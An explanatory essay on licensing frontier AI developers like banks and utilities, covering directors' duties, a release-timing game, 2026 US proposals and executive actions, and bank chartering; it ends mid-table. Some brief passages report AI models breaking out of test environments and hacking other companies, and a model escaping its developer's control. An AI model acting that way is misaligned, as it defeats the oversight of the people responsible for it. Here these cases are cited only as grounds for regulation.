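# Licensing frontier AI developers on the model of banks and public utilities

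## What is a developer license, and which two routes to restraint might it join?

A developer license is government permission to build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and building them without it would be illegal. The companies that would need one are called frontier developers, and *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts their number in the United States at five to ten. A government could attach conditions to the license and revoke it if a company broke them. Banks already operate on these terms, and public utilities such as electric companies operate on somewhat different ones. The National AI Charter Act, a framework from October 2026, would apply the bank model to AI.

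One reason to want such a license is that competition can push a developer to release a model before a rival does, even when it has good grounds to hold the model back for more testing. Lawmakers have two routes to more restraint. A regulatory mandate is a legal rule that binds all competitors, whatever their directors want. Corporate-purpose reform changes what a company is for and whose interests its directors must weigh. The two usually belong to separate bodies of law, and it isn't obvious that one license could serve as both.

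### Registration, licenses, charters and supervision

The word "license" has a broad meaning in American law. The National Archives' text of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, the statute on how federal agencies make decisions, defines it to include permits, certificates, approvals, registrations and charters. A bill to "license" AI developers could therefore require anything from filling in a form to meeting obligations close to a bank's.

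Registration puts a person or a product on a government list. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *How to Register Your Drone*, a hobbyist pays $5 for a registration that covers all their drones for three years. Registration does not mean approval, and the FDA, which regulates medical devices, warns that sellers may use the words "FDA registered" to mislead buyers into thinking it does.

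Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues for registering frontier models in roughly this thin sense. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how much computing power and data went into a model, what tests they ran and what they know about its risks. They would not have to meet a safety standard. But Hadfield would also penalize commercial buyers who failed to check that a model was registered. Suspending a registration could then shut the model out of the market quickly, which already brings the scheme some way toward a license.

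A license adds the requirement that an official give approval beforehand. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, describes a license as an act of exclusion that also brings responsibilities. His example is the English alehouse. Parliament began requiring licenses for pubs in 1552 to control "abuses and disorders", and the license came with expectations about how both the publican and the customers behaved.

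A license can cover a product or the firm behind it, and aviation uses both kinds. The FAA's *How it Works* explains that a manufacturer with a new aircraft applies for a type certificate, which approves the design. An airline needs an air carrier certificate. Under the law set out in the FAA's *Introduction to Certification*, the regulator issues one after investigating whether the airline has the right equipment and can operate safely. Federal regulations in the eCFR bar a company from even advertising flights without authorization.

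*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) raised the possibility of licensing the product, by requiring a license to deploy a frontier model and potentially to develop one. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the company, though they leave open how strictly. Their best evidence concerns SB 1047, a bill that California's governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below that threshold but could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A threshold based on a company's yearly spending on AI research would not depend on the size of any one model.

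Whether a license attaches to the developer or only to the model also matters for directors' duties. A model has no board, so a license that attaches only to the model can stop a release but does not change the duties of the people running the company.

A charter is a license that also creates or defines the company. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* describes a typical Delaware corporation's charter as allowing any lawful business by any lawful means. Older charters were much more restrictive. Hadfield recounts how rulers gave guilds exclusive rights to particular trades and colonial powers chartered the first companies for overseas trade and exploration. A national bank's charter is closer to these older charters because it limits what the bank may do.

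Supervision is what officials do once a company is inside the regulatory system. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, defines it by two elements, strong powers to gather information and discretion to act on it. For example, the federal meat inspection rules in the eCFR list standard speeds for slaughter lines, but the inspector in charge may order a line to slow down where, "in his judgment", nobody could inspect the carcasses properly at the current speed. Supervision of nuclear power is more intensive. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, keeps at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, who watch operations daily and may stay at one site for no more than seven years.

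In the AI version that Wills proposes, the law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model above some threshold of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Supervisors could then see unreleased systems, delay a deployment or, in an extreme case, revoke a license. The prohibition matters because, as *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* points out, without some threat of punishment supervisors would be well informed but unable to restrain the company.

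### What directors owe, and to whom

A company's board of directors sets its strategy and hires and fires its executives. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty toward those they serve. Delaware law is the usual reference point because so many large American companies incorporate there. The State of Delaware describes loyalty as acting in good faith for the corporation and its stockholders, without self-dealing, and care as making informed decisions and critically reading what management provides.

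Courts enforce the duty of care lightly. Under the business judgment rule, a judge will not second-guess a decision that a board made with due care and in good faith, even if it turns out badly, so long as most of the directors had no conflicting interest in it. A Delaware court will normally step in only if the directors were grossly negligent, and a company's charter may exempt them from paying damages even then. The reasoning is that stockholders want directors to take risks, and directors who feared a lawsuit after every failure would take too few.

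Shareholder primacy is the view that directors should run a company for the financial benefit of its shareholders. Under Delaware law, directors of an ordinary corporation may weigh other groups' interests only so far as doing so advances the stockholders' financial interests, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). In the best-known statement of this rule, a 2010 case about the classified-advertising site craigslist, Chancellor William Chandler held that directors who choose a for-profit form must promote the corporation's value for its stockholders, and added, "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." Many commentators took the ruling as decisive, according to *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark* (2017). Miller (2023), in *Delaware Law Requires Directors to Manage the Corporation*, thinks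 the Delaware Supreme Court settled the question long ago, but complains that eminent law professors have been publishing the opposite for decades.

For a board deciding whether to release a model, the quarrel probably matters less than it seems to. If the directors want another six months of testing, they can argue that a disaster would ruin the company's reputation and bring lawsuits. Because that argument rests on the stockholders' interests, the business judgment rule will very likely protect them. Their legal position would be much weaker if they announced that they were making the stockholders poorer for the public's sake. So the law allows an ordinary board a fair amount of restraint but requires hardly any beyond obeying existing rules.

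The duty does not extend to the wider economy either. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Vice Chancellor Laster (2024) dismissed a suit by a Meta stockholder who argued that sensible investors spread their money across the whole market, so directors who serve investors must avoid harming the economy as a whole. Laster held that directors owe their duties to the stockholders of their own firm, as holders of that firm's stock. He saw the stockholder's complaint as a case of externalities, the costs of an activity that fall on outsiders. For example, a factory with a cheap, dirty process keeps all the extra profit, while its neighbors bear most of the pollution. Laster listed the usual remedies, which come from outside the firm: a prohibition, a tax equal to the harm, or subsidies for cleaner competitors.

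### Two labs and a release date

A hypothetical example shows why each route to restraint might fail or succeed. Two labs, A and B, have each finished a new model. Each can delay its release for more safety testing or rush it out, and each lab's earnings depend on what both labs choose.

| | B delays | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A delays | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 3, B earns 12 |
| A rushes | A earns 12, B earns 3 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

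If B delays, A earns 12 by rushing and 10 by delaying. If B rushes, A earns 6 by rushing and 3 by delaying. A earns more by rushing in both cases, so a board that looks only to its stockholders rushes whatever it expects B to do. B's board faces the same payoffs and rushes too. Each lab ends with 6, although each would have earned 10 if both had delayed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Neither board has breached any duty, and the table leaves out the harm that a rushed model might do to outsiders.

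If only A's purpose is reformed, its directors put the public first and delay, while B still rushes. The public benefits, because there is one hurried release instead of two. But A earns 3 instead of the 6 it would have earned by rushing, and its restraint doubles B's earnings to 12. If that happens with every new model, A will struggle to raise money for the next one, and its careful board may soon have no frontier model to oversee.

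A mandate changes the payoffs. If the government charges a penalty, p, to any lab that rushes, rushing earns 12 − p against a rival that delays and 6 − p against a rival that rushes. Delaying earns 10 and 3 in those cases, so it is the better choice against a delaying rival once p is above 2, and against a rushing rival once p is above 3. With a penalty above 3, both labs therefore delay, neither pays the penalty, and both earn 10. On these figures, even the most shareholder-minded board should welcome the rule, provided it also binds the other lab. If only A faces the penalty, A delays, B rushes, and A earns 3 again.

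A weaker penalty makes the outcome less stable. At 2.5, each lab prefers to delay if it expects the other to delay (10 against 9.5) and to rush if it expects the other to rush (3.5 against 3), so the outcome depends on whether the labs trust each other. A fine of 10 with a one-in-four chance of being caught has the same effect, because it averages out to a penalty of 2.5. Supervision could help by raising the chance that the government notices a lab rushing.

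Purpose reform could in principle do what the penalty does, if it reached both labs. Suppose the law made each board count the public harm from rushing against the decision to rush, and each board valued that harm at more than 3. Both boards would then choose to delay without any fine. But outsiders cannot easily see what directors weighed. The minutes of a board that honestly considered the public and rushed anyway look much like those of a board that only pretended to.

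### The three-part test

A license joins the two routes to restraint only if it meets all three of these conditions:

- it binds every competitor;
- it changes what directors must weigh or answer for;
- it attaches a sanction to breach of that duty.

The penalty in the example binds every competitor and stops there. A lab that rushes pays, and its directors owe what they always owed.

A license counts as corporate-purpose reform only if it adds to the duties directors already have. Any mandate arguably changes those duties a little, since by the State of Delaware's account directors may not break the law to make a profit and must try in good faith to see that the company has policies for complying with the rules that apply to it. But directors of every Delaware corporation already have that duty, for environmental and labor law as much as for anything else, and if it counted, every regulation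 would qualify as corporate-purpose reform. A license could add, for instance, a duty to weigh serious harms that no rule yet forbids, or personal responsibility for the lab's safety decisions.

The public benefit corporation, by contrast, changes what a company's directors must weigh but does not bind its competitors. Delaware created this form of for-profit company in 2013, and some AI companies have adopted it. Nearly two dozen such corporations now trade on public markets or plan to soon, according to Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*. Directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects and a public benefit named in its charter. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a company has to elect the form, so lab A could choose it and lab B could decline, which is the case where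 A ends with 3.

Enforcement is weak too. Under the same statute, the public benefit does not give directors a duty to members of the public, even those who might be harmed. Only stockholders can sue over how directors balance the competing interests, and together they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A big institutional investor can easily meet this threshold, but someone injured by a rushed release cannot bring such a suit unless they own the stock.

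Even when stockholders get into court, a generous safe harbor protects directors if their decision about the balance was informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Delaware's Court of Chancery first ruled on these directors' duties in July 2026, in a dispute over a financing that could raise investors' stake in a company from about 25% to nearly 85%. The plaintiffs, who were current and former stockholders, mainly complained that the board had not checked the market for a better deal. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco report in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that the judge confirmed that the directors' purpose differs from that of an ordinary board, then applied the safe harbor and dismissed the claims.

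## Who has proposed licensing frontier developers, and how close is the United States to doing it?

As of early December 2026, no federal law requires AI developers to hold a license. But since June, the Trump administration has gotten two leading developers to withdraw or hold back their strongest models, and it has drawn up, but will not publish, a framework for reviewing releases. On December 3, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced a bill that would legally require approval before release. The idea goes back at least to 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive recommended it to Congress.

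### The first proposals, 2023 to 2025

Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023 that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licenses. Later that month, Microsoft published a blueprint that called for licensing the most capable models and the data centers that run them. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, released a framework under which companies building advanced general-purpose models would register with an independent oversight body and keep their licenses by testing the models, managing risks and reporting harmful incidents.

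The most careful argument from that year is in *Frontier AI Regulation*, whose 24 authors included researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper compares a license to deploy a model to the approval of a new drug. It says a deployment license alone might come too late, because thieves could steal the model, or the developer could use it internally, before its release. A development license could therefore require good security and a risk assessment before each new training run. A government could license either the activity or the company. But the paper says that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers more than the risks justified, and it reserves licensing for systems that might cause large-scale harm where weaker measures look inadequate. It also cites a January 2022 poll in which 52% supported government pre-approval of certain AI systems, and an April survey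 that put support at 70%.

Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, describes how licensing at every stage might work for OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft would need one license for the data center, and OpenAI would need a second to train a model there and a third before offering the model to customers. The license conditions Smith discusses are security against theft, testing during and after training, and monitoring once the model is in use.

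The early proposals covered models, data centers and the companies behind them, but none gave directors a duty to the public. *Frontier AI Regulation* comes closest when it mentions that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can bar people from serving as directors of listed companies, but it cites this power only as an example of how a regulator can shut someone out of a market.

Hawley and Blumenthal returned in 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have kept an advanced system out of interstate commerce until it met safety criteria in a Department of Energy testing program, as Nextgov reported in *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). That is a license for a product, though the bill's stated purposes were mostly to gather test data on which Congress could base later rules.

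### How a voluntary framework came to work like a license

The administration's position changed in the spring of 2026. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026), officials had for months dismissed national security worries about AI and mostly tried to override state safety laws. Then in April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to hack computer systems.

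On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", with the help of a classified test of hacking ability. Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom they select together with officials. That release may come well before the public launch. The order disclaims any authority to create a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and it gives nobody a right to sue the government.

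Early commentators criticized the order for different reasons. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought it set up a workable framework but should have made it compulsory. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, was more worried by how much it left to executive discretion, outside ordinary rulemaking and the courts. Four days after Heath's article appeared, the Commerce Department took significant action using powers it already had.

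On June 12 the department imposed export controls on Mythos and on Fable, the version Anthropic had released to the public. The Brennan Center (2026) described the result as a chaotic federal ban on foreigners using the model. The whole public, Americans included, lost access, presumably because Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the models returned on July 1, after 19 days.

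OpenAI had planned a broad launch of GPT-5.6 for June 26, but at the government's request it released the model that day only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes this as a concession under pressure and warns that such limits could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

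The administration finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, is suing to enforce its request for information about the framework, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. According to Conner, it was still unclear in mid-October which models the framework covers, who has been able to read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

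Conner also wrote the most detailed case for calling all this licensing, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. It argues that no single step creates a license, but that through the steps together officials now set the standard a model must meet, choose who gets it early and decide when the public may have it. OpenAI agreed to a request two weeks after seeing the government switch off a competitor's product, so its agreement is weak evidence that the request was optional.

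This is mostly right, except that no law required OpenAI to get approval before launching GPT-5.6. The company instead faced the threat that the Commerce Department might make the model unsellable afterwards. To a company about to spend heavily on a launch, that threat is probably hard to distinguish from a legal requirement. The difference matters a good deal in court, because a company that complies with a request has no order to appeal.

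The system is also an erratic way to restrain competitors. A firm that holds back under pressure can lose customers to a rival that rushes, as lab A can when it alone faces the penalty. The Center for American Progress describes a worse case, in which a president blocks one company's model but allows a model from a competitor in which his family has invested. It also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done much the same.

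The informal system is still growing. In early December a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### An industry regulator on the model of FINRA

Some people inside and outside the administration want to replace these improvised interventions with a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA. FINRA is a private organization of securities brokers that writes and enforces rules for its industry under SEC supervision. Membership is compulsory. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas 2026) suggested an AI equivalent in April, and Google adopted the structure in June. In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he wanted such a body working before the end of the year. The same month, Bloomberg reported that Treasury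 Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a version that would report to the SEC.

These proposals left most of the institutional detail open, and Thomas tries to fill it in. Any company that maintains a model trained with at least 10^26 computing operations would have to join. That threshold is close to the one in California's SB 1047, and Thomas accepts that it measures the size of a training run, not what the model can do. But here it applies to the company, so a developer with one model that large would be a member whatever the size of its next release. The government supervisor could update the threshold and designate individual firms that had structured themselves to stay below it.

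The body's technical staff would draft safety rules, its board would approve them, and the supervisor would also have to approve them before they took effect. Thomas expects that an industry left to itself would write one set of rules that satisfied the statute and then stop. The supervisor could therefore request a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the body's response was inadequate.

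Every model, including those a developer keeps for its own staff, would have to pass safety tests before use. Examiners would also audit how companies select data, train models and monitor them after release. The body could order extra testing or stricter monitoring for lesser failings, while the supervisor would handle large fines and suspensions. A company could appeal to the body's board, then to the supervisor, then to a federal court. Thomas also thinks that developers would want enforcement, since each benefits when examiners scrutinize a rival.

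The companies might regulate themselves too gently, so Thomas would give independents a board majority similar to FINRA's, which has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. A candidate would need majority support from the industry governors and, separately, from the sitting independents. A levy on providers of computing power would fund the body, so no single developer could threaten to withhold the money. The levy would have to cover engineers who cost roughly $1 million a year each. Thomas admits that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same freedom to hire and spend. Congress has never done so, but it has set up several bodies of this kind, including one for horse racing.

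Almost all of this concerns the regulator's board, and the developers' own boards would keep their current duties. Under the plan, safety officers who sign off on a company's tests could need a personal license from the industry body, and the risk of losing it would give them a reason not to sign off improperly. The directors who decide whether to listen to them would face no comparable risk.

### What Congress has in front of it

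A compulsory body of this kind would need a statute, and Congress has been producing drafts since the summer. On June 4 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act that ran to more than 250 pages. According to the Cato Institute, it combined transparency requirements for developers with programs for research, education and cybersecurity. It would also have overridden some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock called it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because of the authority it took away from the states.

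In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. Its duties, which increase with the developer's size, include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the floor, Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

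OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework in June. It calls for evaluations of severe risks, transparency reports that allow comparison between companies, outside audits and a "procurement gate", which would tie government purchases to the requirements. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that these measures depend on testing methods and metrics that do not yet exist and would have to be developed first. Every proposal to license models based on test results faces the same difficulty. Smith had already called the science of evaluation immature in January 2024.

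Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a stronger plan in the November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess risks and submit to outside testing, evaluators would work inside the labs, and the government could block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. A license to release models would not cover this work inside the company. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it covers. The suspicion has some basis, since established developers can afford compliance more easily than newcomers can, but it doesn't show that the restraint would be fake. *Frontier AI Regulation* raised the same concern in 2023.

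Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the most dangerous AI systems rather than license them. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to Reason magazine, Casar in November named a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI as a priority for the next Congress.

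The bills became more demanding in the last weeks of the year. On November 19, Democratic Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Representative Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. In her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs cites models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies, and promises civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. A fuller discussion draft followed, and Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3.

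Hashim and colleagues compare MONITOR and SAFE with a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Only MONITOR would create a full licensing regime, in which developers would need approval before every release of an advanced model. Under SAFE, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Officials could also cap how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let them ban fully automated AI research. Most of that would start only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get the power to halt a model.

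The National AI Charter Act framework appeared in the same season and is the only proposal that makes the license a charter. The main terms of the other proposals are compared below.

| Proposal | What triggers the duty | Who decides | Sanction | Duty on directors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De facto system, since June 2026 | A model with advanced hacking ability | White House, NSA and Commerce Department | Threat of export controls | No |
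| FINRA-style body (Thomas's version) | Maintaining a model trained with 10^26 operations | Industry body under a government supervisor | Extra testing, fines, suspension | No, but safety officers could need a license |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Building frontier models | Outside auditors and federal evaluators | Loss of government sales | No |
| Great American AI Act draft, then FRONTIER Act | Being a large developer of advanced models | Independent auditors; in the revised bill, also a Commerce regulator | In the revised bill, an order blocking the model | No |
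| Amodei's plan | Training or using a much stronger model | Government, with evaluators inside labs | Order blocking training | No |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence or its "precursor" traits | Congress, through the ban itself | Prohibition | No |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Using or releasing a frontier model | Commerce Department | Civil penalties, liability, halting orders | No |
| MONITOR Act | Releasing an advanced model | Commerce regulator, relying on independent verifiers | Refusal of approval | No |

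The last column hardly varies. A Senate draft from September comes closest to filling it. The draft would create a "duty of care" for AI firms and a power to block unsafe models, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). But the duty would fall on the firm, so its stockholders would bear any damages or fines, and directors already have to consider costs to stockholders. By the three-part test, the stronger bills would bind every competitor that sells in the United States but would not change those competitors' purpose.

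None of the three bills is close to passing. Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control Congress from January, which should help. President Trump could still veto a licensing statute, and Maloy is so far the only Republican backing any of the bills.

### Would a statute make the power less arbitrary?

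Much of the criticism of the present arrangement concerns how much freedom it gives the president. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that, before an election, counts the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner but not the Democratic National Committee, or that secretly demands changes to what a model will say. Anthropic was already fighting the Defense Department in court when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on its models, and because of the secrecy, outsiders cannot tell how much the controls were meant to address a danger and how much to punish an opponent.

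The usual reply is that a statute could limit officials' discretion by setting criteria for refusing a model, requiring written reasons, imposing a deadline and giving the developer an appeal. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, provided that the government discloses each use of it and companies can go to court. It also suggests a congressional override. The override is weaker than it sounds, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can undo executive decisions only by passing a law. The president could veto that law, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both houses.

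Some of these protections already exist for ordinary licenses. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that wants to withdraw a license must normally first give the holder written notice of the facts and a chance to comply. The agency can skip this step if the holder broke the rules deliberately or public safety requires it, and a regulator shutting down a dangerous model would surely invoke public safety. Companies have even less protection under export controls, because Congress exempted those controls from most of the act, including its provisions on judicial review. That exemption helps explain why export controls were such a convenient tool in June.

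The First Amendment may require more. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people get permission before they speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and bring the matter promptly before a judge. In 1999 a federal appeals panel applied this reasoning against export controls on encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, had needed a license to publish source code, and the panel objected that officials had boundless discretion and no firm deadline. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the decision is not binding precedent.

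Courts have not settled whether any of this protects an AI model. The panel in Bernstein's case relied on the fact that programmers read source code to exchange ideas, but a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, convey nothing to a human reader. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building the safeguards into a licensing law anyway. This seems sensible, since the same safeguards also address the complaint about arbitrary power. Without them, a court could strike down the whole regime after developers had spent years adapting to it. That risk is greatest for rules on open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left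 the government little room to regulate them.

Administrative law is another reason to want a statute. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to authorize an agency clearly before it claims power over a matter of great economic and political importance. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. No agency has clear authority to license AI models, and one that stretched an older statute to cover them would probably lose if a developer sued.

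Criteria for blocking a model are hard to write. In October Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). A president would struggle to use so narrow a power against a political enemy, but officials might also struggle to prove that a disaster was imminent. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

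Deadlines involve a similar trade-off, because they restrain officials only if missing one has a consequence. If a missed deadline means approval, an untested model goes on sale whenever the evaluators fall behind. If it means refusal, officials can block a model by doing nothing. Appeals are also of limited help. The government held up Anthropic's models for 19 days and GPT-5.6 for 12, and few lawsuits get far in that time. A developer that will need approval for its next model also has good reason not to sue over the current one.

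Thomas points out that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, following the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Thomas prefers a private body mainly for its expertise and speed, but also because the president could not dismiss its board. However, the Constitution limits how much power Congress can give private organizations. The body's rules cannot take effect until a government supervisor approves them, and some courts have indicated that the supervisor must also be able to edit them. Giving the supervisor more power to edit the rules makes the arrangement safer in court, but it also makes it easier for a president to control the rules through the supervisor.

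## What must a bank do to get and keep its charter and deposit insurance?

A new American bank needs a charter and approval for deposit insurance before it can take insured deposits from the public. Either a state or the federal government can issue the charter. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, issues federal charters, which create national banks, the kind that the National AI Charter Act framework copies. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) grants the insurance and repays depositors if the bank fails. If a holding company will own the bank, the Federal Reserve must approve that too.

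### The application

The organizers file one joint application with the OCC and the FDIC. The OCC's *Becoming a National Bank* encourages them to talk to every agency involved well before they file. The application contains a business plan, financial projections and details about the proposed directors and executives. The OCC considers whether those people are competent, whether the bank will have enough capital, and whether it can reasonably expect to make a profit while operating safely. Preliminary approval lets the organizers raise money and finish hiring, and the OCC issues the charter once the bank is ready to open. The OCC usually adds conditions. A common one bars the bank from departing significantly from its business plan in its first three years unless the OCC agrees.

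The FDIC must weigh seven factors listed in section 1816 of title 12 of the US Code. Four are financial: the bank's financial history and condition, its capital, its earnings prospects and the risk it poses to the insurance fund. The other three are the "general character and fitness of the management", the "convenience and needs of the community to be served", and whether the bank's corporate powers fit the purposes of the law.

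The statute doesn't assign weights or minimum scores to these factors. Officials can reject a bank with plenty of capital because they don't trust the people who will run it. The "convenience and needs" factor is more unusual, since the founders of an ordinary Delaware corporation never have to show that anyone needs their company.

Regulators also check later buyers, because the initial checks would achieve little if the founders could then sell the bank to anyone. A person who wants to buy 25% of a bank's voting shares, or in many cases only 10%, must give the regulator 60 days' notice. The regulator can block the purchase because of the buyer's competence, integrity or finances. A company that wants control needs the Federal Reserve's approval to become a bank holding company, and must then stay out of most non-financial business. The bank itself must go back to the OCC for mergers, new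 branches and certain changes to its capital, according to the OCC's *General Policies and Procedures*.

### Examinations, ratings and the community

Examiners fully examine each bank every year, or every 18 months if it is small and in good condition. Dedicated teams monitor the largest banks all year and compare each bank's practices with those of similar banks.

The examiners rate six things, whose initials spell CAMELS: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (the ability to pay out cash when customers want it) and sensitivity to market risk. Each gets a score from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient). The bank also gets an overall score, which the Federal Reserve says is not an average of the six. The scores are confidential, so customers and investors cannot punish a bank for a bad one. But a bad score can raise the bank's insurance premiums and stop it from expanding.

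Banks have a separate obligation under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, which Congress passed after lenders had refused mortgages across whole neighborhoods, many of them Black. Regulators grade how well each bank meets the credit needs of its entire community, including low- and moderate-income areas. They publish the grades, and nearly all banks pass. Regulators cannot fine a bank for a poor grade, but they must consider its record when it applies to merge or open a branch. A bank in the middle of a merger therefore has a strong reason to lend more in poor neighborhoods, while a bank with no plans to grow has little reason beyond protecting its reputation.

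### From a private warning to receivership

An examiner who finds a problem usually starts by issuing a confidential "matter requiring attention", or MRA, which the bank is expected to fix. The Federal Reserve also issues a more urgent kind, the "matter requiring immediate attention". In the normal process described in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016), the bank then writes a plan, and supervisors approve it and track the bank's progress. If the bank is too slow, they can move to a memorandum of understanding, which is still private, and then to public orders, fines or limits on growth, dividends and mergers.

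Formal sanctions depend heavily on the phrase "unsafe or unsound practice". The regulator can order a bank to stop such a practice, and can issue a temporary order before the case is decided if waiting would probably make the bank insolvent. The practice can also lead to fines on the bank or on individuals. The statutory maximum for reckless conduct is $25,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation, and the limit is much higher for people who knowingly cause a substantial loss.

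Regulators can also remove an officer or director and ban that person from the banking industry. They must show that the person's misconduct harmed the bank or its depositors or enriched the person, and that it involved dishonesty or a willful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety.

The FDIC can end a bank's insurance after giving it notice and a hearing. Existing deposits stay insured for at least six months, which gives customers time to move their money. The final step is receivership, in which the agency that chartered the bank closes it and appoints the FDIC to take over. The FDIC usually sells most of the business to another bank, often over a weekend, and shareholders normally lose their entire investment.

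Supervisors have good reasons to hesitate before closing a bank, but in the 1980s they left hundreds of insolvent savings institutions open too long, and the eventual losses cost taxpayers more than $100 billion. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to act as a bank's capital falls past fixed thresholds.

### One bank's fall through the thresholds

A bank's capital is the value of what it owns minus what it owes. Suppose a bank has $1 billion in assets, mostly loans, and owes depositors $930 million. Its capital is $70 million, or 7% of assets. When borrowers default, the bank writes down its loans but still owes depositors the full $930 million, so every dollar of loss comes out of capital.

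| Total losses | Assets | Capital | Ratio | Category | Main legal consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000m | $70m | 7.0% | Well capitalized (5% or more) | None |
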